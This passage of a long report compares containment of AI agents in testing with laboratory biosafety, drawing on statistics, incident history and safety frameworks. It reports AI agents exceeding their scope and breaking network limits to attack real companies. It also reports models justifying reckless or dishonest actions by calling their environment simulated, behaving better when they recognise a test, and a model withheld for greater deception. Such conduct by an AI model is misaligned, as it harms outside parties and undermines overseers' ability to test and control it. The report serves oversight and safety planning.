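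Anthropic gives several reasons for caution about the absolute rates. An automated auditor ran the scenarios and tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. The models were also right whenever they concluded that their surroundings were fake. In every run with severe harm, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 described the whole environment as fake in 76% of its runs with severe harm. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people it met for bots or actors.

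A model that harms only what it calls a simulation might leave real systems alone if it identifies them correctly, but Mythos 5 wrongly called the internet a simulation during the real incident. Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had recognised as real, which did not happen in the harmful runs in this exercise. Simulations can also make a model look safer than it is, since it may behave better when it recognises a test.

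Replaying real transcripts avoids some of the artificiality, but the results still depend heavily on the starting point. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the record of the Mythos 5 incident up to the point where that model committed to its plan, and Opus 5 declined to proceed every time. Opus 5 almost always went ahead when it was given the internal research model's record up to the point where that model began engaging its target's neighbours. These replays covered a single turn and started from another model's actions, so they are weak evidence about what Opus 5 would do from the beginning.

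### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a team runs n independent tests and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p for which this probability is 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, 100,000 further runs would contain about 300 failures.

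The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but showing this by testing would take a very large number of tests. To lower the upper limit to one expected failure in 100,000 runs, the team would need 300,000 clean tests, three times the number of runs it plans. To show that the chance of any failure in those runs is below 5%, it would need nearly six million.

Failures this rare have already led to incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which it believed its models could have reached the internet. It found the six runs behind its first three incidents, or about one run in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have contained none of the six about 96% of the time.

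The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, and they seldom are. Anthropic acknowledges that repeated samples from the same point in a transcript are highly correlated, so extra samples add little precision. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. For 1,000 runs spread over 20 tasks, 50 per task, with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 25.5. The 1,000 runs are then equivalent to about 39 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 7.5%. This correction is rough, but it shows why adding tasks usually helps more than repeating the same ones.

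Failures also cluster. The four Opus 4.7 runs that attacked the same company are closer to one event than to four. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions by calling the environment simulated, and most of these episodes came from one group of computer-use tasks. Even a very large test set could miss this behaviour if it lacked such tasks. When agents communicate, their failures are linked more directly, because the first can cause the rest.

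Some problems remain however many tests a team runs. The 3/n rule covers only runs drawn from the same conditions as the tests. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope, so clean results on other exercises could not have put an upper limit on the failure rate for that one. Tests can also be too short. In the Opus 4.7 transcript that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent spent about 1,800 actions on its permitted target before it found the real company, so a test that stopped after 1,000 actions would have recorded a clean run. A new version of the model also needs new tests, because the old results came from different weights.

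### Which forecasts a team can use

A team can forecast an average score quite well if the model, tasks and conditions stay the same. It can also estimate how often a known type of failure occurs in conditions it can reproduce, and detect large differences between models, such as the gap between Mythos 5 and its successors in the hacking exercise. Small differences may be due to chance. If each model had 150 runs, sampling error alone would be about seven percentage points either way for the two newer models, which is too large to distinguish their rates of 31% and 33%.

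Conditional forecasts are probably the most useful for planning. The incidents and simulations both suggest that an agent with an impossible task, unclear limits and a working connection is much more likely to go out of scope. The team can't predict which agent will do so or when, but it can check beforehand that each task has a solution and that the prompt states the scope. Anthropic has since added tests for impossible tasks and is adapting its evaluations to include groups of agents and runs of thousands of turns, which should identify some types of failure that would otherwise be surprises.

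No current method reliably predicts the first appearance of a new type of failure, the rate of a rare one in untested conditions, or how a large group of agents will behave when small groups have behaved well. Better tests will improve these predictions, but the theory of computation rules out any general procedure for predicting what every program will do. A team that has completed 1,000 clean runs and plans 100,000 more should therefore choose containment that would hold if the agents in 300 of those runs tried to get out, and should plan for more than 300 if the agents can exchange messages.

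## What biosafety practice does and how laboratories have leaked

Microbiologists also have to choose containment before they know exactly what will go wrong. Biosafety is the set of practices, equipment and building features they use to keep dangerous microbes away from laboratory staff and everyone else. Laboratories have a long record of accidents, and many of the best-known began with something mundane, such as a leaking drain or bacteria that staff wrongly believed were dead.

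### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Biologists sort microbes into four risk groups by the danger they pose to an individual and to the community (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026, *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*). Group 1 microbes do not cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 microbes cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Group 3 microbes cause serious or fatal disease but pose a low risk to the community, and treatment may exist. Group 4 microbes are dangerous to the community as well, and there is usually no treatment.

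A biosafety level describes a laboratory and the way people work in it, and each level adds to the requirements of the one below. The choice of level starts with the microbe's risk group but also depends on the planned work. Growing a large quantity of a bacterium, or doing anything that throws droplets into the air, is more dangerous than examining a small sample.

| Biosafety level | Typical microbes | Working practices and primary barriers | Secondary barriers |
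|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains | Open bench, gloves and coats, hand washing | A door and a sink |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access; a safety cabinet for work that may splash or create droplets | Self-closing doors; equipment for sterilising waste |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | All open work in a cabinet; extra protective clothing, and respirators where needed | Two sets of doors; air that flows inwards and does not recirculate |
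| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply | A separate building or sealed zone; airlocks; filters on incoming and outgoing air; treatment of all liquid waste |

The US biosafety manual distinguishes primary barriers, which are safety equipment, from secondary barriers, which are features of the building, according to a summary by ABSA (2022), an association of biosafety professionals. The usual primary barrier is a cabinet that draws air in at the front, away from the worker's face, and filters it before blowing it out. The strictest type of cabinet is a gas-tight box with gloves built into the wall. The building should contain anything that escapes from the cabinet. Fans keep the air pressure in the laboratory lower than in the corridor, so that air leaks in rather than out, and an airlock preserves the difference when someone opens a door.

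Many experiments require equipment available only outside the high-level laboratory, so staff first kill the microbes with heat, chemicals or radiation, a step called inactivation. They then check that it worked by trying to grow microbes from the treated material, because the people who handle it next will no longer be wearing their protective equipment.

All of these measures depend on staff using them properly. Garbuglia and colleagues cite experiments with fluorescent tracers that found between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 pipetting steps, depending partly on the worker's experience. They also cite a survey in which 69% of laboratory workers answered questions about laboratory ventilation correctly, compared with 43% of students.

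### Committees and rules since Asilomar

Biosafety began as a response to infections among laboratory staff. Arnold Wedum, who ran safety at the US Army's biological weapons laboratories, described classes of safety cabinet in 1953 and proposed four levels of risk in 1969. Genetic engineering then raised a different problem, because nobody knew how dangerous the new organisms would be. In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different species.

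In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, to decide how this research could resume. They agreed that most of it could, if the containment matched the estimated hazard. They also recommended using weakened organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory. The PARC researchers later made a similar choice by giving their worms no code for writing to a machine's disk.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into its Guidelines in 1976. Institutions that receive NIH money for this research must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them from outside the institution. The committee reviews each proposal, assesses its risk and decides what containment it needs before work begins (Batalis, 2024, *Anticipating Biological Risk*). This gives someone other than the researcher a say, but the institution appoints the committee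 and has an interest in the research going ahead.

The biosafety levels come from a separate manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH first published the manual in 1984. It is advice, not regulation, and according to its foreword, no single document can cover every combination of risks. AI developers have since modelled their own safety levels on it.

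The NIH Guidelines apply to genetic modification, an imperfect measure of danger, so they cover many harmless modified bacteria but not an unmodified culture of anthrax. NIH has updated them repeatedly. NIH (2024), for example, clarified how to contain organisms with gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a population. The most dangerous microbes come under a separate federal programme for "select agents", which applies regardless of who funds the work. Batalis points out that the other American rules cover only federally funded research.

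NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, proposes to replace the Guidelines with a policy on all biohazards, including unmodified microbes that cause human disease. The policy would cover every such project at an institution that receives any NIH money, even projects with other funding. It would still not cover private companies with no NIH money. Comments closed on 19 October. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) summarises a separate White House policy of 28 July, which restricts some research abroad and experiments that make microbes more dangerous.

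The NIH draft also relaxes some controls. A committee currently needs NIH's approval to lower the containment of any project, according to the draft's table of changes (NIH, 2026). Under the draft, NIH would decide only on first requests involving microbes in groups 3 and 4, and a single committee member could approve some kinds of lower-risk research. In return, institutions would have to post all their incident reports on a public website, whereas outsiders currently have to request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

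### Missing filters and leaking drains

The deadliest known laboratory release of anthrax happened on 2 April 1979, at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk that was producing the bacterium as a weapon. According to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme who heard the story from others, workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter and left a note about it, but the supervisor did not record the removal in the logbook. The next shift found nothing in the log and started the machines, which blew spores out over the city for hours.

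The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues reported in 1994 that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. They identified at least 66 deaths, while other sources put the total above 100. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

At Pirbright in England, a government institute and a vaccine manufacturer shared a site, and both worked with the foot-and-mouth virus, which infects cattle and pigs. The manufacturer treated its waste water once and sent it through underground drains to a final treatment plant. Live virus could remain in the water between the two stages, so the drains were part of the containment, but they were old and cracked. Official investigations in 2007 concluded that virus had probably leaked into the soil, and that vehicles had then carried contaminated mud past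 nearby farms. The outbreak infected animals on eight farms. For several years, the organisations concerned had discussed replacing the drains, but nobody had provided the money.

A worn-out safeguard also caused one of the largest known outbreaks from a laboratory accident. In 2019, a *Brucella* vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and live bacteria escaped into the air. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 10,528 infections.

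In these cases, the safeguard had probably been adequate until it was removed or wore out. A committee that reviews a project before it starts will not catch a filter that someone removes later or a drain that cracks after 20 years. Only repeated inspection can catch such failures, and it must be combined with a rule that work stops when a barrier is out of service.

### Microbes that were supposed to be dead

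In June 2014, a CDC laboratory in Atlanta prepared anthrax bacteria for colleagues who worked with less protection. Staff tried to kill the bacteria with a method they had not verified for anthrax spores, which are much harder to kill than growing bacteria. They watched test plates for 24 hours, saw no growth and sent the material out. About a week later, someone noticed bacteria growing on a plate left in the incubator. Dozens of staff may have been exposed, but none fell ill.

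The US Army made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. Its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah irradiated anthrax spores to kill them, then supplied them to other laboratories for research. In May 2015, a private laboratory in Maryland grew bacteria from one of these samples. Dugway had been sending live spores to dozens of laboratories in the United States and abroad for more than a decade. When the Defense Department tested the batches still in stock, 17 of 33 contained live spores. Dugway had tested its batches before shipping them, but the tests failed to detect the live spores.

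Suppose that 20 live spores remain in a batch and a test for them samples 5% of the liquid. Each spore has a 95% chance of being outside the sample, so the chance of missing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Even a test that detects every spore in its sample would pass more than a third of such batches. Damaged spores may also take days to grow, and a test that ends after 24 hours will miss them. Anyone reporting a negative result has to state how much the test could have missed, and the same applies to clean test runs of an AI system.

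Inactivation failures are especially dangerous because they bypass all the barriers at once. Staff take the material out through the airlock themselves, and the people who receive it see no reason to wear respirators. Similarly, in Anthropic's 2026 incidents, everyone relied on a statement that the machines were offline, which nobody had checked. The sixth edition of the CDC's manual added an appendix on inactivation and verification. NIH (2026) includes inactivation failure in its draft template for reporting incidents.

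### Infections that nobody recognised

An infected worker can also carry a microbe out of the laboratory. Klotz (2019), in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, considers undetected and unreported infections a main route by which disease could spread into the community.

The last person known to have died of smallpox was Janet Parker, a medical photographer who fell ill in Birmingham, England, in August 1978, ten months after the last natural case. She worked in the university's medical school, one floor above a smallpox laboratory. Doctors took about two weeks to identify the disease. Parker died in September, and her mother caught the virus but survived. An official inquiry thought the virus had probably travelled from the laboratory through an air duct, but a court heard evidence against this and acquitted the university in 1979, and the route is still unknown.

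SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, escaped from laboratories in three places after the 2003 epidemic had ended. In August 2003, a student in Singapore caught it while working with a West Nile virus sample that someone had accidentally contaminated with the SARS virus. The laboratory kept poor records and had not trained him adequately. That December, a researcher in Taiwan caught it while cleaning up a spill in a laboratory at the highest biosafety level. He flew to a conference in Singapore before he noticed symptoms, and stayed at home for several days after they began.

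The worst of the three outbreaks started at China's National Institute of Virology in Beijing in early 2004. Investigators concluded that staff had failed to kill the virus completely before taking it out of a high-containment laboratory and working with it in an ordinary one. An infected student travelled by train between Beijing and her home province before anyone recognised her illness. Her mother, who had nursed her, died. Blacksell and colleagues count 11 cases and 747 people exposed in the Beijing outbreak, compared with one case each in Singapore and Taiwan.

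Regular testing might catch such infections earlier, but high-level laboratories do not normally test staff who feel well. In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated a laboratory with 20 workers in a community of 1,000 people. One worker caught a virus similar to the original strain of COVID-19. Without testing, the infection grew into an outbreak of at least 50 people in 42% of simulations. Weekly tests reduced this to 20–30%, depending on how sensitive the tests were and how fast the laboratory isolated people.

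Cohen and colleagues assumed that the tests never gave a false alarm. Twenty workers who each take one test a week take 1,040 a year, and if one in 200 tests of healthy workers comes back positive, the laboratory would have about five false alarms a year. Real infections are so rare that staff could easily learn to dismiss a positive result. A second, different test would help, though it would delay isolation.

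### How often laboratory infections happen

The record of accidents is badly incomplete, partly because a worker who reports one may be blamed and the laboratory may lose its funding (Manheim and Lewis, 2022). *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) collects 71 events, some of them deliberate attacks, from news stories, official documents and other sources. An earlier review that searched only the medical literature had found three of the 71.

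Accident reports can also be slow to reach an institution's own leaders. In early 2014, another CDC laboratory accidentally contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with the far more dangerous H5N1 strain and sent it to an Agriculture Department laboratory. The recipients discovered the mistake in May, but the CDC's leadership did not hear of it for about six weeks.

The most useful rates therefore come from groups of laboratories that had a duty to report. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) uses American data on select agents. It reports 4 infections at biosafety level 3 over about 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for a year), or about 0.2% per laboratory per year.

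If the risk of an infection stays at 0.2% per laboratory per year and the laboratories are independent, the chance that ten laboratories operate for ten years without an infection is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. The chance of at least one infection is therefore about 18%, which is substantial for an organisation that funds all ten, even though the risk looks negligible to the head of any one laboratory.

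Four infections are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% range for the true rate is about 0.05% to 0.5% a year, which would put the chance of at least one infection in the ten laboratories between 5% and 39%. Lipsitch and Inglesby say "at least" 0.2% because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at levels 2 and 4, while the four infections come only from level 3. Unreported infections would raise the rate further.

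Their other source gives a much higher figure. Level 3 laboratories at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases recorded 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003. At 2,000 hours a year per worker, that is about one infection per 100 years of full-time work. A laboratory with ten full-time workers would have about a 9% chance of an infection each year, more than 40 times the figure from the select-agent data. The records cover different periods and practices, and many laboratories may use their level 3 rooms only occasionally, which could explain part of the gap. A planner would still need to know how many hours people will work before choosing one of these rates.

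The virologist Ron Fouchier, who had created a form of H5N1 that spread between ferrets, considered both figures far too high for his own laboratory. He estimated less than one infection in ten million worker-years after allowing for its extra precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed his reasons for thinking such laboratories were so much safer. No laboratory could confirm his estimate by experience, so it would be credible only if the precautions were known to fail independently. The accidents at Dugway and Pirbright are reasons to doubt such assumptions.

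An infected worker also may not start an outbreak. For a highly transmissible flu virus, Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of wide spread from one infected worker at 5% to 60%. Multiplying this by the 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory-year gives a risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year of starting a pandemic. The wide range comes from simple models and applies to very few laboratories. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 release reports made to the CDC from 2004 to 2010, of which 11 involved infections. None of the 11 people died or infected anyone else. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the microbes on the American list do not spread easily between people, and 11 cases without further spread are compatible with a chance of up to about 24% that an infected worker infects someone else.

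### Whether the levels reduce accidents

The evidence for individual barriers is good, because engineers can measure how much a filter captures and which way air flows through a door. Some changes in practice also had an obvious basis. Laboratories that banned pipetting by mouth, for example, removed a known cause of infection. In a 1915 study of 50 laboratory typhoid infections, the route was known in 23 cases, and in 16 of those the worker had sucked liquid into a pipette by mouth.

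The effect of a whole level on accidents is much harder to measure. Blacksell and colleagues found reports of 309 laboratory infections between 2000 and 2021. Group 2 microbes caused 81% of them, group 3 microbes 13% and group 4 microbes 1%. But far more people handle group 2 microbes, many of them students, and nobody knows how many hours they spend doing so, so these figures don't show whether the stricter levels work. The same review found 16 escapes from laboratories, 12 of which involved group 3 microbes. Journalists and officials are more likely to notice an escape of SARS than one of *Salmonella*, so this doesn't prove that stricter laboratories leak more.

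The counts depend on how researchers search. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, more than twice as many as the earlier review, although they covered only about three more years. The number of laboratories is also uncertain. Garbuglia and colleagues cite worldwide totals for level 4 laboratories that range from 43 to 110. The totals differ partly because some sources include laboratories that are planned or under construction.

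Comparisons over time have similar problems. A large American survey published in 1951 found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths across about 5,000 laboratories. Blacksell and colleagues think infections have probably become less frequent since then, perhaps because of better practices, but warn that the known cases could be a small fraction of the total. Vaccines, antibiotics and diagnostic methods improved over the same period, so even a real decline would not show how much the biosafety levels contributed.

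Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69% of infections to procedural errors, which include choosing the wrong equipment as well as careless handling, and they reasonably recommend better training. But training may not be enough, and procedures that experienced staff still get wrong may need redesigning. El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, examined nine incidents that led to infection and found that most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience.

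Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, argue that biosafety lacks basic research on how accidents happen. They encountered this problem when their firm assessed for NIH the risks of making flu and coronaviruses more dangerous. AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, describes a more recent report that calls for research into what causes splashes and spills and what protective equipment staff need.

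NIH's draft could improve the data by making institutions use one reporting form and publish the results. It would also let a single committee member approve work with unmodified group 2 microbes, the group behind most recorded infections. That change may be reasonable if it gives committees more time for microbes that could start an epidemic. To judge whether it is, researchers would need to know the hours worked at each biosafety level as well as the number of accidents reported.

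## Setting a containment level for an AI system

A biosafety committee chooses a laboratory's containment level based on how dangerous the microbe is and what work the staff plan to do with it. Several AI developers have adopted policies for making a similar decision about their models. They specify in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards each ability requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 such policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

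Under the policies' if-then rules, a developer must meet a set standard of protection if a sign of risk, such as a score on a hacking test, reaches a threshold. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) add that a developer should first state how much risk it will accept, so that outsiders can judge whether the safeguards match the threshold. A developer that cannot meet the standard should pause development or deployment until it can.

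Stelling and colleagues scored 12 policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept. The scores measure what companies promise in writing, and they may do more or less than that.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely modelled on biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously to a limited degree. Anthropic planned to define the higher levels later. Kasirzadeh objected in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance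 and Safety Frameworks* (2024) that such open-ended levels create uncertainty, and that nothing held a developer accountable for putting a dangerous model at too low a level.

Later versions of the policy separated a model's abilities from the safeguards they require. In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training build a biological or similar weapon. The safeguards included classifiers for dangerous biology questions and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. With a limit of 10 megabits a second, for example, a thief would need more than nine days to copy a terabyte of weights.

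These levels offered little protection against the accidents of 2026. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic's thresholds in November 2025 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the automation of AI research. Anthropic set no threshold for hacking, so a model could get much better at breaking into computers without moving up a level. The limit on outgoing data protected the weights, but Anthropic's agents later attacked outside companies without moving any weights.

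Version 3 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It centers on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports, and drops Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI systems that speed up AI research. It is meant for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger of this kind, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with no precedent. For hacking, the framework has these rules:

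| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of important weaknesses | Strong security during development; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

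At OpenAI, a group of senior staff judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July intrusion, was at the High level. OpenAI's framework had warned that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But its table requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour only for "large-scale internal deployment", and it is unclear whether a test with tens of thousands of agents counts. OpenAI also put autonomous replication in a separate group of abilities for further research, without High or Critical thresholds.

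OpenAI had not finished working out how it would respond to a model at the Critical level, as a contemporary critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out. The company had no such model in April 2025 and expected to update the framework before it had one.

### The controls on Astra

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical for hacking. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It restricted the model's network and tool access, strengthened protection of the weights, and extended automated monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including training and tests. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

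OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the compute needed to run the monitored models by about 20%.

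OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model broadly two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged its limits on Astra's hacking abilities would also stop some agencies and businesses from using those abilities for defence.

The framework called for halting development at Critical, but OpenAI halted only some of the work. It could argue that in early August it only suspected the model was Critical, and that the halt was meant to last only until it had specified adequate safeguards. However, OpenAI wrote those safeguards itself within weeks, and also decided whether they were adequate. It had expected to finish the revision before any model reached Critical, but the revision was still under way on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety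 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The threshold probably caused some of the pauses, since OpenAI tied specific restrictions on Astra to the 7 August finding. But OpenAI had already stopped many research workloads immediately after the Hugging Face incident, without a new rating, and it gave both events as reasons for slowing down.

OpenAI has since paid more attention to how it uses a model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out different safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, adds that every research task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence,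 that the risk is acceptable). This is closer to biosafety practice than rating the model alone, because reviewers also consider the planned work.

### Where the comparison with biology fails

A leaked copy of an AI model's weights is as capable as the original and does not weaken with age, whereas a stock of microbes can die in storage or lose its ability to cause disease, and many microbes soon die in sunlight or dry air. The nearest AI equivalent of the weakened organisms recommended at Asilomar is an agent that has no access to its own weights, or to the passwords and money it would need to operate elsewhere.

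Unlike a microbe, an AI agent may also search for a way out. A laboratory's air filter stops the same share of particles whether or not there is a gap in the next room, but an agent may look for the gap. IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID* reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the intruders in July, most of which failed. If 17,600 independent attempts each had a one in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 83%. A barrier therefore has to withstand persistent attempts to defeat it. OpenAI now tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet.

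An AI system can change greatly between tests. Microbes mutate, but a laboratory can freeze a sample, and a species usually stays in the same risk group for years. Developers can preserve a model's weights more reliably than that, but they keep training them and connecting the model to new tools. People may also find better ways to use a model after it is tested, so OpenAI treats any single measurement of its abilities as a lower bound. A containment level should therefore have an expiry date and apply only to one version of the model, with a stated set of tools and a maximum run length.

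Software has one advantage over pathogens, since people can sometimes repair or stop it remotely. A company can fix a vulnerable server within hours, whereas a new vaccine usually takes months or longer. An AI agent also needs a running model, so IBTimes UK overstates the difference when it writes that a pathogen needs "a host, a border, and time" while an agent needs only an open connection. If the model is still on its developer's machines, the developer can switch it off, which nobody can do to a virus. This advantage mostly disappears once someone else has the weights.

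A pathogen's host range, the set of species it can infect, has no close equivalent for an AI agent that can find new software weaknesses. Foot-and-mouth virus threatens cattle and pigs, so officials know which farms to protect. An ordinary computer worm is also limited, because it can infect only machines with a particular weakness. But the agent can extend its range during a run, so a hazard estimate cannot be based only on the machines that are vulnerable today.

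Because of these differences, developers can't simply copy the equipment and procedures of a biosafety level. They can still use the method, which is to assess the agent together with the work, set requirements before starting, and have someone else review the decision.

### Who sets the level

In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) attacks the lack of outside control over AI companies. She satirizes the companies' incidents by retelling them as virus leaks. In her satire, one laboratory's viruses infect a competitor and later the Australian government, while another laboratory boasts about how dangerous its viruses are. A fictional member of the public keeps asking for an investigation and outside oversight, but the laboratories continue to regulate themselves. Rasmussen contrasts this with virology, which works under institutional,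 local, federal and sometimes international rules.

Her main complaint is fair. OpenAI chose its own thresholds, rated its own models and needed no outsider's permission to restart its cyber tests on 7 July. Her account of virology is too favorable, though. Pathogens have leaked from regulated laboratories, and the American rules leave gaps for private companies. Still, biologists covered by the rules often need approval from a committee with outside members before they start, and AI developers have mostly had no equivalent.

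The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank in Boston, praises OpenAI's openness about Astra but points out that OpenAI both defined the "Critical" threshold and did the assessment. Other companies use different scales. Google DeepMind (2025) grades models by Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. A testing company that works for several developers therefore cannot assume that similar-sounding ratings require the same network controls.

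The November 2026 proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* reportedly calls for public hazard levels modelled on nuclear categories and biosafety levels. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance sorts nuclear material into three categories, mainly by type and quantity. Two kilograms of unirradiated plutonium, for example, is in Category I, which requires the strictest protection. Nobody has an instrument that measures an AI model's ability to escape the way a scale measures the weight of plutonium.

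In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposes that developers show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Companies could all calculate it the same way if they agreed on the text and the method. But perplexity measures general ability, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they hack or how willingly they go beyond a task's scope. OpenAI also proposes using other evaluations and making the first threshold depend on how well people can monitor the model.

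Governments can also set levels. China's AI safety framework has five tiers of risk, and *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) places AI applications that design pathogens in the "major" or "especially major" tier. Developers can learn from such tiers which uses worry the government, but a team would still need more detailed rules to set up a particular test.

The argument for graded levels, even imperfect ones, is that people decide what containment to require before they are under pressure to continue. A written threshold also lets outsiders notice when a company weakens it. When Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, critics could point to the earlier text. But a level can create false confidence if staff treat it as proof of safety, and it does little good if the company can lower it whenever it is inconvenient.

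### Deciding not to run

A scale of containment levels needs a point at which work stops. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and often leave unclear who has the final say. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then announce the change publicly, keep its protections stronger than the competitor's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

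Competition makes it harder for developers to stop. After an agent got past its network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It later complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. A common rule for stopping would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, but a body run by the developers would be open to Rasmussen's objection.

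OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. The High and Critical thresholds mainly measure what a model can do, so a company that relied on them alone could have missed this reason to cancel. Behaviour matters at least as much before a test as before a release, because the usual safeguards may be off during the test.

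### A worked example

The four levels in this example are this report's own, and no developer or regulator has adopted them. At level 1, an agent works in an ordinary sandbox with internet access. At level 2, it can reach only approved destinations, and a live monitor can stop the run. Level 3 keeps the monitor but removes every path to the internet, including paths through shared services, and uses at least two independent barriers. Level 4 adds dedicated hardware, and a person checks everything that leaves it.

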